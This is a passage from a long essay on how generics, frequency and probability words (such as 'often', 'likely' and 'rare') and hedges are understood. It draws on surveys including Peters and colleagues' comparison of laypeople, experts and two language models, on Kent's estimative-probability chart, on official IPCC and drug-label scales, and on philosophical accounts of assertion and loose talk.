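In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether scientists and the public understand research conclusions the same way. Their participants were 192 laypeople (people with at most an undergraduate degree) and 240 experts with a graduate or professional degree, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. They also collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 through the models' public websites.

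Each participant rated 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent articles, half from psychology and half from biomedicine. Six were generics, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", six were in the past tense, and six were hedged (two with "might" and four with "the study suggests that"). Different participants saw the same conclusion in different forms, so the comparison between wordings does not depend on which findings were more believable. Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"), how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

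Across all groups, including the models, participants rated past-tense conclusions 0.36 points lower than generics for generalizability, and hedged ones 0.30 points lower. They rated past-tense conclusions 0.05 points higher than generics for credibility, and hedged ones 0.14 points lower. They rated both slightly lower than generics for impact. Scientists therefore have little reason to worry that the past tense will make their conclusions less credible.

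The differences between groups were larger. The table shows how far each group's ratings of generics were above or below laypeople's. An asterisk marks a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

| Group | Generalizability | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17* |
| Other scientists | −0.23* | −0.12* | −0.16* |
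| Other experts | 0.04* | 0.00* | −0.04* |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

Psychologists and biomedical researchers interpreted the generics more narrowly than laypeople did, while the two models interpreted them more broadly than laypeople did. Advanced education alone doesn't seem to explain the experts' caution, since the 39 experts in other fields did not differ clearly from laypeople, though that is a small sample. ChatGPT-5's credibility ratings were more than a full point above laypeople's on a five-point scale.

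Changing a conclusion from a generic to the past tense did little to make lay readers more cautious. The change lowered psychologists' generalizability ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's. Peters and colleagues conclude that advising scientists to write in the past tense may not prevent the public from overgeneralizing.

At the end of the survey, participants chose the best way to report that a treatment had a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Of the people who chose an option, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", 16% preferred "XYZ was an effective treatment", and 6% preferred the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its responses, and in some explanations it described that wording as "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use". DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the generic in 4%.

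Hedged conclusions were rated less credible even though "the study suggests" was popular, probably because Peters and colleagues grouped that phrase with "might" when they analyzed the ratings. Many participants disliked "might", and one complained that such a conclusion "doesn't need any study at all to say that". The −0.14 figure averages both hedges, so it doesn't show whether "the study suggests" lowers credibility.

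The gap between laypeople's and experts' ratings may not measure public error. Nobody established how widely each conclusion applies, so the laypeople may sometimes have been closer to the truth. For example, more than one study supports the benefit of statins. Participants might also have given a sentence a high rating because it sounds broad, without believing that it applies broadly. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two. The scale also does not suit every conclusion. One is about a vaccine for children aged 2 to 71 months, and it is unclear what it would mean for that to apply to "all people".

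The models' high ratings are open to the same doubts. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by citing related findings, which may be a good reason for confidence. The ratings also don't show how the models write, though they fit with an earlier finding by Peters and Chin-Yee that models summarizing research often turn qualified claims into generics. And two models from 2025 are a small sample.

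### Mistakes about causes

A listener can get the prevalence right and still be misled. Haslanger (2010), in *Ideology, Generics, and Common Ground*, considers, for example, the claim that women are more submissive than men. People who say this can often point to supporting facts, but she argues that asserting it ordinarily permits listeners to infer that those facts hold because of something about women themselves. If they hold because of the social relations women live in, the inference is wrong and the assertion helps to hide the real cause. Haslanger calls such assertions "systematically misleading", even if the facts behind them are correct.

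She adds that denying the generic blocks the inference. This is a good reason to object when somebody says it, but denying it as a policy is risky for a speaker who also wants to avoid falsehoods, because the generic may be true. Stating the cause seems safer. "Girls play with dolls, which is what toy shops sell them" leaves much less room for the idea that girls are born wanting dolls.

Some experiments support Haslanger. In one, which Neufeld and colleagues describe, Rhodes and others read adults and young children a picture book about invented people called Zarpies. Some heard generics ("Zarpies sleep in tall trees"), and others heard about individuals ("this Zarpie sleeps in tall trees"). They then answered questions such as whether a Zarpie child adopted by other people would take after its Zarpie mother. Those who heard generics were more likely to treat being a Zarpie as something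 inborn.

Neufeld and colleagues reply that the experiment compares generics with the wrong kind of sentence. A sentence about one Zarpie differs from a generic in two ways, since it is neither generic nor about Zarpies at large. When Hoicka and others compared generics with sentences using words like "most", both led people to expect a new Zarpie to sleep in tall trees, but neither made people more likely to think the habit was inborn.

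Noyes and Keil distinguished between believing that a group is a real kind, whose members share many properties, and believing that something internal makes the members alike. Generics had a large effect on the first belief but only a small one on the second. People inferred an internal cause when the property was biological, as in "men grow beards", but not reliably when it was social. Vasilyeva, Gopnik and Lombrozo found that adults and children of five or six readily explained a generic by outside circumstances if the experimenters gave them a cue.

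Neufeld and colleagues also doubt that frightening generics are especially prone to inflation. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and others told some people that invented creatures called glippets love to play with fire, and told others that glippets love to play with toys. The people who heard about fire were less willing to expect a new glippet to fit the description they had heard. Someone who stays out of the water after hearing that sharks attack bathers has not necessarily overestimated the risk, because even a small chance of an attack may be reason enough.

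The reply succeeds against the claim that generics have a unique power to create stereotypes. It is weaker against Haslanger, whose argument doesn't require generics to be unique. If "most women are submissive" suggests the same false cause as "women are submissive", a speaker has reason to avoid both. Without a cue, most of Vasilyeva's participants did explain the pattern by something internal. Neufeld and colleagues accept this last point, and they don't deny that generics sometimes contribute to stereotyping. But their evidence undermines the idea that a speaker can solve the problem by changing the grammar without giving the explanation.

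### A true answer to the wrong question

On 27 April 2020, Daniel Koch of the Swiss Federal Office for Public Health said that "children are not infectious" when explaining why grandparents could now hug their grandchildren. Some news outlets reported that children cannot pass on the virus, and others that they rarely do. Bowker, in *A Problem for Generic Generalisations in Scientific Communication*, uses the remark to describe a way of being misled that doesn't depend on how an average listener would understand the claim.

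Bowker argues that the difference didn't matter at the press conference. If children never spread the virus, grandparents may hug them, and he assumes the same is true if children generally don't spread it. Koch's listeners could therefore get the right answer without settling what he meant. But people went on to quote him in the debate about reopening schools, where the answer did depend on what he meant. If children can't transmit the virus, there is no reason to keep schools closed on their account, but if they just generally don't, many children mixing in classrooms could still spread it too much.

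Bowker opposes a ban on generics in science. A ban would be a drastic change, since DeJesus and others found at least one generic in the title, highlights or abstract of 89% of 1,149 psychology articles. Generics are also often shorter and easier to understand than the findings behind them. For example, Koch may have relied on research about the expression of particular genes in cells of the nose, lungs and gut, and reading that research out would have helped few grandparents.

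Generics can also express a connection that counting leaves out. "Most people with disease X develop disease Y" could be true just because most people develop Y, whereas "people with disease X develop disease Y" indicates that the two are connected. Suppose an experiment shows that people who gave up red meat had less bowel cancer, and the researchers are nearly certain that the diet was responsible. "In this study, the group that gave up red meat had a lower rate" is safe but leaves out the diet's effect. "Giving up red meat reduces the risk of bowel cancer" includes it, even if the researchers don't know how the effect works. If they use only the safer sentence, they may mislead readers into underestimating the result.

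This defense is strongest when the researchers have good evidence of a cause. It doesn't justify writing "people" when every participant was white and middle-class, and Bowker recommends naming the group instead. It also doesn't show that a generic must stand alone. The researchers could say that giving up red meat reduces the risk of bowel cancer, then add a sentence saying by how much.

Bowker advises thinking about which questions a sentence might seem to answer. Koch could have said that children with COVID-19 pose a low risk to their grandparents. That is just as easy to understand, and nobody would take it for a statement about schools. It is still a generic, and "low" is vague, but it stays close to the question Koch was answering.

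### Answering for a misreading

Speakers can't be responsible for everything listeners make of their words, but "what I said was true" is sometimes a poor excuse. Reuter and colleagues imagine a company that advertises "some of our cereal boxes have a toy" when only 2 boxes in 100,000 do. The company might win in court by arguing that "some" requires only one. Parents who bought the cereal would still be right to feel cheated, because the company knew the figure, could tell what buyers would think, and profited from their mistake.

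A speaker can be responsible for misleading someone without any such motive. The pharmacist gains nothing if her patient overestimates the risk of liver failure. But she knows how rare it is and can guess that the patient doesn't. Adding the figure would take her a few seconds. If she leaves it out and he stops taking a medicine he needs, she is partly to blame. If he had asked only which side effects to report to a doctor, "liver failure" would have been a good answer, and a mistaken idea of its frequency would have done him little harm. How much she should tell him depends on the decision he is about to make, as well as on what she can foresee.

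It also matters how easily the speaker could have found a better wording. If the pharmacist had no figure, she could hardly be at fault for not giving one, though she could still say that the effect is much rarer than it sounds. A rule that held speakers responsible for every foreseeable misreading would push them toward the kind of "might" sentences that survey participants disliked. One participant called such a conclusion so guarded that "it avoids stating anything at all".

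Peters and colleagues found that psychologists and biomedical researchers distinguished between generics and past-tense conclusions more sharply than laypeople did. This counts against a further excuse scientists may feel they have, that they write for colleagues who know a generic has limits. If experts silently added those limits, they should have rated generics and qualified conclusions as about equally broad. They seem instead to hear the generic as a broad claim and to distrust it. A scientist who would distrust a generic in someone else's abstract should be able to foresee the same problem in her own.

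Koch's case is harder, because the misreading arose when others applied his words to a new debate. Bowker holds that journalists should have been more careful, but thinks it would be a mistake to blame only them if communicators can do something too. It seems fair to expect a speaker to anticipate questions that people are already asking, though not every possible use of a sentence. Swiss schools were closed when Koch spoke, so the question of reopening them was foreseeable.

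A language model usually has less information about its reader than a pharmacist has about her patient, but its developer is better placed than Koch was to foresee a misreading. A press officer gets one attempt at a sentence, whereas a developer can show typical answers to a few hundred people before release, ask how they understood the answers, and change how the model words such claims. With so many users, a misreading that one reader in a hundred makes will happen constantly. Leaving the judgment to the model alone would be unwise, because ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 both rated generics as applying more widely than the laypeople did.

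## What do "often" and "usually" mean in numbers?

A speaker who worries that a bare generic will mislead can add a frequency word such as "often" or "usually". This helps only if the listener takes the word to mean roughly the proportion the speaker has in mind. Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and drug regulators have tried to ensure this by defining their words.

### "A serious possibility"

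In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent's 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds this phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, answered 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

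Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart to prevent this. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but the distinctions were too fine for the evidence analysts usually had. They then started from the numbers and settled on five grades. "Almost certain" meant 93% (give or take about 6 points), "probable" 75% (±12), "chances about even" 50% (±10), "probably not" 30% (±10) and "almost certainly not" 7% (±5). The grades leave gaps, so a 15% chance is too high for "almost certainly not" and too low for "probably not". Kent reserved "possible" for events that analysts could not put odds on, and he wanted them to stop writing "serious possibility".

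Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that such definitions give language a bogus precision. Kent conceded that many readers would miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chose it, but added, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it." The CIA wrote in a later introduction to Kent's essay that his efforts to quantify these judgments "did not prevail".

At about the same time, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials. Wark counted a consensus on an expression if at least 70% of answers were within ten percentage points of the most common one. "Probably" met this standard, with 90% of analysts answering within ten points of 75%. "Serious possibility" did not, since only 49% of analysts were near the most common answer. Words for quantity also did badly. For "many", 40% of respondents rejected the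 idea of giving a range, and the most popular range was 10 to 1,000.

### Typical readings

Kucharski, in *CAPphrase*, has since collected far more answers, through an online quiz in which over 5,000 people gave each of 19 probability phrases a number from 0% to 100%. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated averages from the answers of 5,174 of them. (For hedges that language models themselves produce, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected human scores for a much wider range of wordings.)

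Two papers cover frequency words, which the quiz did not include. *Sometimes, often, and always* (Bocklisch, Bocklisch and Krems, 2011) reports the answers of 85 German students who were asked how many work tasks out of 100 each of 11 such words typically stood for. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) pools studies of how English-speaking laypeople interpreted such words in health contexts. The table gives some typical values. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far people's answers tend to lie from the average, in percentage points.

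| Word or phrase | Average reading | Spread | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, rarely | 10% | Study averages from 7% to 21% | Andreadis and colleagues |
| Sometimes (*manchmal*) | 33% | SD 11.0 | Bocklisch and colleagues |
| Often (*oft*) | 70% | SD 12.9 | Bocklisch and colleagues |
| Most of the time (*meistens*) | 75% | SD 9.1 | Bocklisch and colleagues |
| Usual, usually | 75% | Study averages from 72% to 78% | Andreadis and colleagues |
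| Unlikely | 19% | SD 11.3 | Thimons |
| Might happen | 40% | SD 17.7 | Thimons |
| Realistic possibility | 57% | SD 20.5 | Thimons |
| Likely | 73% | SD 10.3 | Thimons |
| Almost certain | 94% | SD 5.8 | Thimons |

As a rough estimate, "often" means about 70% and "usually" about 75%. The five-point difference means little, because the two figures come from different languages, people and topics.

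The averages also look more exact than the answers behind them. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, reports that more than half the answers in the quiz were multiples of ten, and that one person in five gave only round numbers. A few high answers raise the averages for phrases at the bottom of the scale. The average for "highly unlikely" is 9% but the median is 5%, and Kucharski suspects that some people misread phrases like this as "highly likely". Most respondents who gave their details were native English speakers, and many were highly educated.

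An average near the middle is particularly hard to interpret. Someone who takes "might happen" to mean only that the event isn't ruled out has no number in mind, but the quiz required one. Wark's survey had the same problem because he recorded a range as its midpoint. He would have recorded Kent's view, that "possible" covers anything from 10% to 90%, as 50%.

### Why no single number will do

People disagree about some words much more than others. In the quiz, a tenth of respondents put "realistic possibility" at 25% or lower and another tenth put it at 80% or higher. British officials define it as a 40% to 50% chance. People agree much more about "likely", with four in five answers between 60% and 85%, and almost everyone takes "about even" to mean 50%. A review, *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, identifies five terms that laypeople and health professionals interpret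 reliably. A speaker who used only terms like these would have to round most proportions heavily.

People disagree more about the numbers these phrases stand for than about how to rank them. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum et al., 2022) describes a study in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 phrases in a similar order but gave them considerably different numbers. It also cites evidence that each person uses such words fairly consistently. A listener can therefore tell that "likely" is stronger than "possible" without knowing how much stronger the speaker means it to be. In the paper's own pooled analysis of 21 studies, the results for 29 of 35 phrases differed between studies by more than chance would explain. Nationality matters less among English speakers, since Kucharski found that Americans gave numbers only about 3% higher than Britons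 did.

How listeners interpret "often" also depends on the base rate they expect. If a surgeon says that an operation "often" leads to infection, a listener might think of one patient in ten, whereas "it often rains here in April" suggests a much higher proportion of days. *When "sometimes" means "often"* (2023) reports experimental evidence of a related effect. When people read a description of how frequently someone did something, they inferred a higher number if the behavior fitted a stereotype, and the effect was larger for words that indicate high frequencies. So replacing a generic about a social group with "often" may not protect the group from the stereotype, because readers who already hold it will take "often" to mean a higher frequency.

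Severity has a smaller effect. Andreadis and colleagues found that people put the chance of a "rare" side effect at 10% if it was severe and 14% if it was mild. For a "common" one, the estimates were 43% and 50%. The base rate may explain this difference too, since people reasonably expect severe side effects to be less frequent than mild ones.

### "Few" and "a few"

Two expressions can describe the same proportion and still suggest opposite conclusions. If 10 patients out of 100 improved, "a few patients improved" and "few patients improved" are both true. "A few patients improved, so it's worth trying" sounds natural, but "few patients improved, so it's worth trying" sounds odd.

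The psychologists Linda Moxey and Anthony Sanford studied this difference by asking people to continue such sentences. After reading that a few of the fans went to a match, people tend to write about the fans who went, but after reading that few went, they often write about those who stayed away, and why.

Two probability phrases can also convey the same number while one emphasizes that something may happen and the other that it may not. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser et al., 2019) describes an experiment in which people considered a medical treatment. Almost three times as many endorsed it when there was "some possibility" that it would be effective as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a control group had given the two phrases the same numbers. Kent noticed the same problem with his chart, which required an analyst to call a 30% chance "improbable". If the event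 is an attack, a 30% chance is alarming, but "improbable" sounds reassuring.

The psychologist Teigen objects to treating probability words merely as imperfect substitutes for numbers. *Non-Truth-Conditional Quantification* goes much further, arguing that the only clear meaning of vague quantity words is the kind of conclusion they support. That is too strong, because "sometimes" and "often" both direct attention to the cases where something happens, yet the German students placed them 37 points apart.

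A speaker therefore has to get both size and direction right. Suppose a company knows that 30% of patients get headaches from its drug. "Most patients don't get headaches" is true, and a patient who guesses 70% from it has the right number. But if she had asked what to watch out for, the sentence would draw her attention away from headaches. Numbers have this problem too, because a 30% chance of success sounds better than a 70% chance of failure. Giving both sides helps, as in "it works for 30 people in 100 and not for the other 70".

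### The climate panel's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines its probability words numerically. "Virtually certain" means a probability above 99%, "very likely" above 90%, "likely" above 66% and "more likely than not" above 50%. "Unlikely" means below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%.

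David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the authors meant. According to Wintle and colleagues' summary, the average answer was 54% for "likely" and 44% for "unlikely". These are only ten points apart, and both are outside the official ranges, even though two thirds of the participants had access to the definitions. A table of definitions did not help. With it, 19% of people's best estimates fell in the official range, compared with 21% for people who had no definitions. Printing the numbers in the sentence itself raised the share to 30%.

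Mistakes account for some of the pull toward the middle. Someone who misunderstands "very likely" can guess far too low but only slightly too high, which lowers the average. But mistakes probably don't explain all of it, because people don't ordinarily take "likely" to mean 54%. Kucharski's respondents put it at 73% with no context, and so did Wintle's participants when they read it in intelligence reports. Something about the climate sentences or the definitions seems to have lowered the figure.

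Readers' opinions may partly explain this. Budescu and colleagues found that people's interpretations were related to their political ideology and beliefs about climate change. Some may have reported how likely they thought the event was, instead of what the authors meant. The definitions are also confusing, because a 95% chance counts as both "likely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues cite a study by Harris and others in which stating both ends of the range, such as "66–100%" instead of "above 66%", led to less moderate readings.

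Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test with 924 members of the public, using sentences from US intelligence reports. The American scale has ranges that don't overlap, such as 5% to 20% for "very unlikely" and 55% to 80% for "likely". Participants gave a lowest, highest and best estimate for each word. The researchers then divided the overlap between a person's range and the official range by the total span of the two. For someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%, the score would be

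$$\frac{15-5}{20-1} = \frac{10}{19} \approx 53\%$$

The average score was 32% for people who saw no definitions, 39% for those who could click on a table, 40% for those who could see the range by moving a mouse over the word, and 66% for those who saw the range in brackets right after the word. Fewer than half of those with the table ever opened it. Even people who saw the range in brackets gave a best estimate outside it 18% of the time.

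Organizations often resist putting numbers in the text because a number can make a judgment look like a measurement. That resistance can fade. Analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit that wrote phrases like "very unlikely (1/10)" for eight years disliked the practice at first but got used to it.

### When "common" means 1% to 10%

The European Commission's guideline for drug labels gives numerical definitions for words that describe how often a side effect occurs. "Very common" means the side effect occurs in more than 10% of patients, "common" 1% to 10%, "uncommon" 0.1% to 1%, "rare" 0.01% to 0.1%, and "very rare" less than 0.01%.

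Laypeople take these words to mean much higher frequencies than the official definitions do. Andreadis and colleagues found that people read "common" as 59% on average and "rare" as 10%, which is a hundred times the official maximum of 0.1% for "rare". In two large studies with 1,053 participants in total, about 70% of readings were outside the official range. The average for "rare" is probably higher than a typical person's reading, because individual answers went as high as 80%. But even a reading of 2% would be twenty times the official maximum.

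In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, Cheung, Wee and colleagues (2010) gave patients a frequency and asked which of the five official words described it. For a side effect that affects 1 person in 200, 45% of patients chose "common" and 29% chose the official answer, "uncommon". For 1 in 4,000, 34% chose "uncommon" and 24% chose the official answer, "rare".

In this test, the most popular answer was only one grade away from the official one. Many patients called a 0.5% risk "common", although laypeople who hear "common" estimate the risk at 59% on average. The same kind of gap appeared with generics such as "lorches have purple feathers". The two tests used different participants, and having to choose among five words for risks from 1 in 5 to 1 in 20,000 probably encouraged people to spread the words across that range. Even so, a regulator who tested a scale only by asking people to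 pick the right word could conclude that it nearly works and miss how badly it informs patients.

Under the guideline, the pharmacist could correctly call her drug's one-in-10,000 risk of liver failure "rare". A patient who took "rare" to mean 10% would overestimate the risk a thousandfold.

### When to add a number

A frequency or probability word is enough if the listener would make the same decision on every plausible reading of it. "Rain is likely" is enough for someone who would take an umbrella at 60% and at 85%. "The operation is likely to succeed" is not enough for a patient who would accept only a chance above 75%, since many people take "likely" to mean less than that and many take it to mean more. The patient needs a number, and will probably welcome it. In 10 of the 12 groups whose preferences Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, most people preferred numbers, alone or with words.

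The number can be a range. A doctor who knows only that a side effect affects between 1 and 10 patients in 100 can say so, which avoids the false precision that worried Kent's opponents. If she has no idea how often it happens, "nobody has measured how often this happens" is clearer than "it might happen", which people put at 40% on average when asked for a number.

It may also be better to give the number without an official word such as "common". In a trial covered by Andreadis and colleagues' review, Knapp and others found that people thought side effects were more likely when they read a drug-label word with a number than when they read the number alone. If "common" makes 3% seem larger, an honest model should leave the word out and say "about 3 people in 100".

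Following an official scale is a weak defense for misleading people when published tests show how they will misunderstand the words, and it is weaker still when they have never seen the scale. If a model copies "common" from a drug leaflet into a conversation without the definition, the user can't know that the word had a special meaning. The scales also differ. A 60% chance is "likely" in an American intelligence report but not in a climate report, and it is "about even" on Kent's chart. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested nine models in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. Even with a fixed list of words, the models matched words to probabilities consistently but not accurately.

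## What does a speaker commit to by hedging or speaking loosely?

In 1973 the linguist George Lakoff used the word "hedge" for expressions such as "sort of", which make the boundaries of a category less precise. "The scarf is sort of blue" makes a looser claim than "the scarf is blue". "I think the scarf is blue" makes the same claim as "the scarf is blue" but commits the speaker to it less strongly. Ellen Prince, Joel Frader and Charles Bosk separated these two uses in a 1982 study of how physicians talk to one another, and called expressions like "I think" shields. The philosopher Peter van Elswyk cites their work in *Hedged testimony* for a rate of about one such hedge every fifteen seconds.

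Whether a speaker is rounding or unsure affects what the listener should do next. A nurse who hears a doctor say that a dose is "roughly 5 milligrams" can ask for the exact figure. If the doctor says "5 milligrams, I think", asking again won't help, and the nurse should check the chart.

### What a plain assertion signals

Van Elswyk's *Hedging in discourse* covers only the hedges called shields, such as "I think", "probably" and "might", and explains how they work in terms of knowledge. Someone who answers "Which plant wilted?" with "the monstera wilted" signals that she knows it did. If she adds a shield, she replaces that signal with a weaker one.

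Two facts about conversation support this. People naturally challenge the plain answer by asking "how do you know?", but that question would be odd if the speaker had said "the monstera wilted, I think". And "I don't know, but the monstera wilted" sounds like a contradiction, even though a plant can easily wilt without the speaker knowing. Adding "I think" before "the monstera wilted" removes the problem. The account also explains why "I know" never works as a hedge, since the plain answer already signals that the speaker knows.

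Whether a word hedges depends on the question being answered. Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, imagine someone saying "Jane probably left the party." If the question was who left, the answer is Jane, and "probably" weakens the speaker's commitment to it. "That's false, only Jack left" is then a fair reply. If the question was who *probably* left, the probability is itself the answer, and the speaker fully commits to it. A forecaster who answers "what's the chance of rain?" with "30%" isn't hedging either.

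Some hedges commit the speaker to very little. "I suspect" expresses her own opinion, but "reportedly" and "I heard" only indicate where the claim came from, so she can say "the shop has closed, I heard, but I don't believe it" without contradicting herself. She can also hedge by citing someone else's opinion. "Theresa thinks the monstera wilted" offers an answer without revealing what the speaker thinks, and "some experts believe" can do the same.

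### What the listener may believe, and who answers for it

Hedges matter most when people rely on each other's word. Without them, a speaker who was unsure of something useful would have to keep quiet or pretend to know it. According to van Elswyk, hedges exist because they let the speaker share the information while warning the listener how risky it is to rely on.

Hedging also protects the speaker's reputation and reduces her responsibility, but van Elswyk doubts that this is its purpose. If it were, listeners would gain nothing from hedges and would have reason to suspect a trick whenever they heard one. English has other phrases for self-protection, such as "you didn't hear this from me" and "don't hold me to this", which don't lower the speaker's apparent certainty. Someone who says "you didn't hear this from me, but they're closing the factory" still sounds certain that the factory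 is closing.

Under Van Elswyk's proposed rule, speakers must be in the epistemic position they signal, whether or not they hedge. Someone who says "it's shut" must know that it is, and someone who says "it's probably shut" must have evidence that makes this probable. Listeners who have only the speaker's word to go on therefore can't justifiably believe anything stronger than she signaled. Hearing "it's possible that the bank is shut" doesn't justify believing that it is shut, though hearing "the bank is shut, I believe" may.

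The speaker's responsibility has the same limit. Suppose she says that the bank may be shut, and her listener tells a friend that it is shut. If the friend asks how he knows, the listener can't refer the friend back to her. She only has to explain why she thought it might be shut, and the listener alone has to justify saying that it is. Likewise, a model that changes "may reduce" in a research paper to "reduces" in a summary becomes responsible for a claim that the researchers never made.

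The rule forbids speakers to sound too sure, but it lets them sound too unsure. Someone who knows that the bank is shut also thinks so, and can therefore say "I think it's shut" without breaking the rule. Van Elswyk accepts that this can still mislead, because "I think" suggests that the speaker doesn't know. A needless hedge is thus rather like the student's true but misleading remark to the dean that the professor was sober yesterday.

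### Is plain assertion already weak?

Not everyone agrees that a plain assertion signals knowledge. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, argue that people constantly and properly assert things they are far from sure of. Their example is Liam, who is expecting John to bring takeout. Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that John will bring Indian food, 25% Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. Asked what John will bring, Liam can say "he'll bring Indian". Or take a host who has received 98 acceptances for a gala. If each guest has an independent 1% chance of not turning up, the probability that all of them come is only

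$$0.99^{98} \approx 0.37$$

but when someone asks how many guests there will be, "ninety-eight" is a perfectly good answer.

Mandelkern and Dorst's boldest case is a lottery with 2,000 tickets. Claire has 500, and 1,500 coworkers have one each. Asked who will win, Jill says "it'll be Claire", although Claire's chance of winning is one in four. Mandelkern and Dorst find this acceptable but expect some readers to disagree. Jill is insincere by Marsili's test, because she is more confident that her statement is false than that it is true. If her answer is still acceptable, the test needs changing for questions with many possible answers. Mandelkern and Dorst would ask whether the statement follows from her best guess. On their view, a good guess balances the chance of being right against how much it tells the listener, so "somebody will win" is a poor guess even though it is certain to be true.

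They also point to how people ask for assertions and report them. "What do you think will happen in the race?" is a normal way to get the answer "Joe will win". Someone who hears Liam's answer about dinner would report that Liam *thinks* John will bring Indian, not that Liam is certain of it.

Their best argument challenges the evidence for the knowledge signal. A game-show contestant says she has no idea when the Seven Years' War started, except that it was in the 1700s. The host tells her to guess, and she says "the war started in 1760". Nobody takes her to be claiming knowledge, and it would be silly to ask how she knows. But it would still be odd for her to say "the war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did", so the oddness must come from something other than a requirement of knowledge. "John will bring Indian, but there's the tiniest chance that he won't" is odd too. If such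 oddness showed what assertion requires, we would have to be completely certain even to say what John will bring for dinner.

Mandelkern and Dorst suggest that speakers have to act certain, but only during a single assertion. The contestant can therefore add, in a separate remark, that 1760 is just her best guess. They admit that they can't say why such a rule would exist, so their explanation of the odd sentences is less satisfying than their criticism of the rival explanation.

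The game show is a good counterexample to the claim that plain assertions always signal knowledge. But in that case, as in the lottery and most of Mandelkern and Dorst's other examples, everyone already realizes that the speaker can't know. Suppose instead that a man at a bus stop asks a stranger when the last bus leaves, and she says "11:40". He will assume that she knows, and if she was guessing, he'll have good reason to be annoyed. Mandelkern and Dorst accept that in many contexts people expect speakers to say only what they know.

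### Leaving the hedge out

Suppose a man urgently needs to deposit a check and asks a woman whether the bank is open. She thinks so but isn't sure. On van Elswyk's account, if she says "it's open", she falsely signals that she knows, even if the bank turns out to be open. On Mandelkern and Dorst's account, the plain sentence leaves it unclear whether she knows, which would be harmless in idle conversation but matters here because he needs to know. On both accounts, she should say "I think it's open".

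The two views differ when a listener wants only a best guess and knows he is getting one. A friend who asks who will win an election doesn't need to hear "I think" before the answer. Van Elswyk's rule still requires the hedge, which seems too strict.

A language model's user is usually more like the stranger at the bus stop. He can't see whether the model looked something up, remembered it well or pieced together a plausible answer, and he often asks because he can't judge the answer himself. So even if Mandelkern and Dorst are right about conversation in general, their view gives a model little excuse for leaving out a hedge. The exception is when the user plainly understands that nobody knows the answer, as with a question about next year's election, though even then the model can easily add "my guess is".

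### "It's three o'clock" at 3:03

Bea tells Alf that it's three o'clock when her watch shows 3:03, so she seems to say something she knows to be false. Mandelkern and Dorst stress that this makes her case quite different from those of Liam and the contestant, who never do so. Bea has no doubt about the time, so if she wanted to qualify her statement, she should say "it's about three o'clock" rather than "I think it's three o'clock".

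On Lasersohn's account, "three o'clock" stands for an exact instant, so Bea says something false when she says "it's three o'clock" at 3:03. The instant has what he calls a pragmatic halo, the times that differ from it only in ways that don't matter in the conversation. For Alf, who is strolling home, the halo might run from 2:55 to 3:05. Bea may say "it's three o'clock" if replacing three o'clock with some time in the halo would make the sentence true, and 3:03 does. "Exactly" shrinks the halo, though not quite to a point, because people accept "exactly three o'clock" a few seconds late.

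Armstrong objects that Lasersohn's account makes nearly everything people say false. If 6:00 is an instant and a bell takes a second or two to ring, "the bell rang at 6:00" can never be true. Lasersohn accepts that result, but it is odd for a theory of meaning, since words presumably get their meaning from how people ordinarily use them.

The linguist Deirdre Wilson and the anthropologist Dan Sperber conclude, more radically, that truth isn't the standard for assertion at all. As Armstrong describes their view, listeners expect a remark to be relevant, meaning that it tells them enough to be worth the effort of understanding it. "Three o'clock" gives Alf all he needs and is easy to understand. Armstrong replies that people can learn the time from strangers, and that it's hard to see why they should trust a stranger who isn't trying to say something true. He adds that thoughts can be imprecise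 too. A man whose watch shows 6:03 may believe that he arrived at 6:00, even though he isn't communicating with anyone.

Armstrong lets a sentence have several literal meanings at once so that he can keep the rule that people should assert only what is literally true. In one of his examples, a conversation leaves open which of three short intervals "6:00" refers to, so "the bell rang at 6:00" expresses three propositions. The assertion is true if at least one of them is true, and false only if all of them are false. On this view, Bea's remark is true because one acceptable meaning of "three o'clock" covers 3:03.

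Carter, in *The Dynamics of Loose Talk*, agrees with Lasersohn that loose remarks are literally false, but adds that what people say can change which differences matter. Suppose Pyotr drives 796 miles from New York to Chicago in twelve and a quarter hours. If his friends want to know when he arrived, "he drove 800 miles" is near enough and "he drove for twelve hours" isn't. If they want to know how many miles he put on the car, the reverse is true. Saying "he drove exactly 796 miles" makes the four-mile difference matter, so nobody can then say that he drove 800.

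### Testing the accounts

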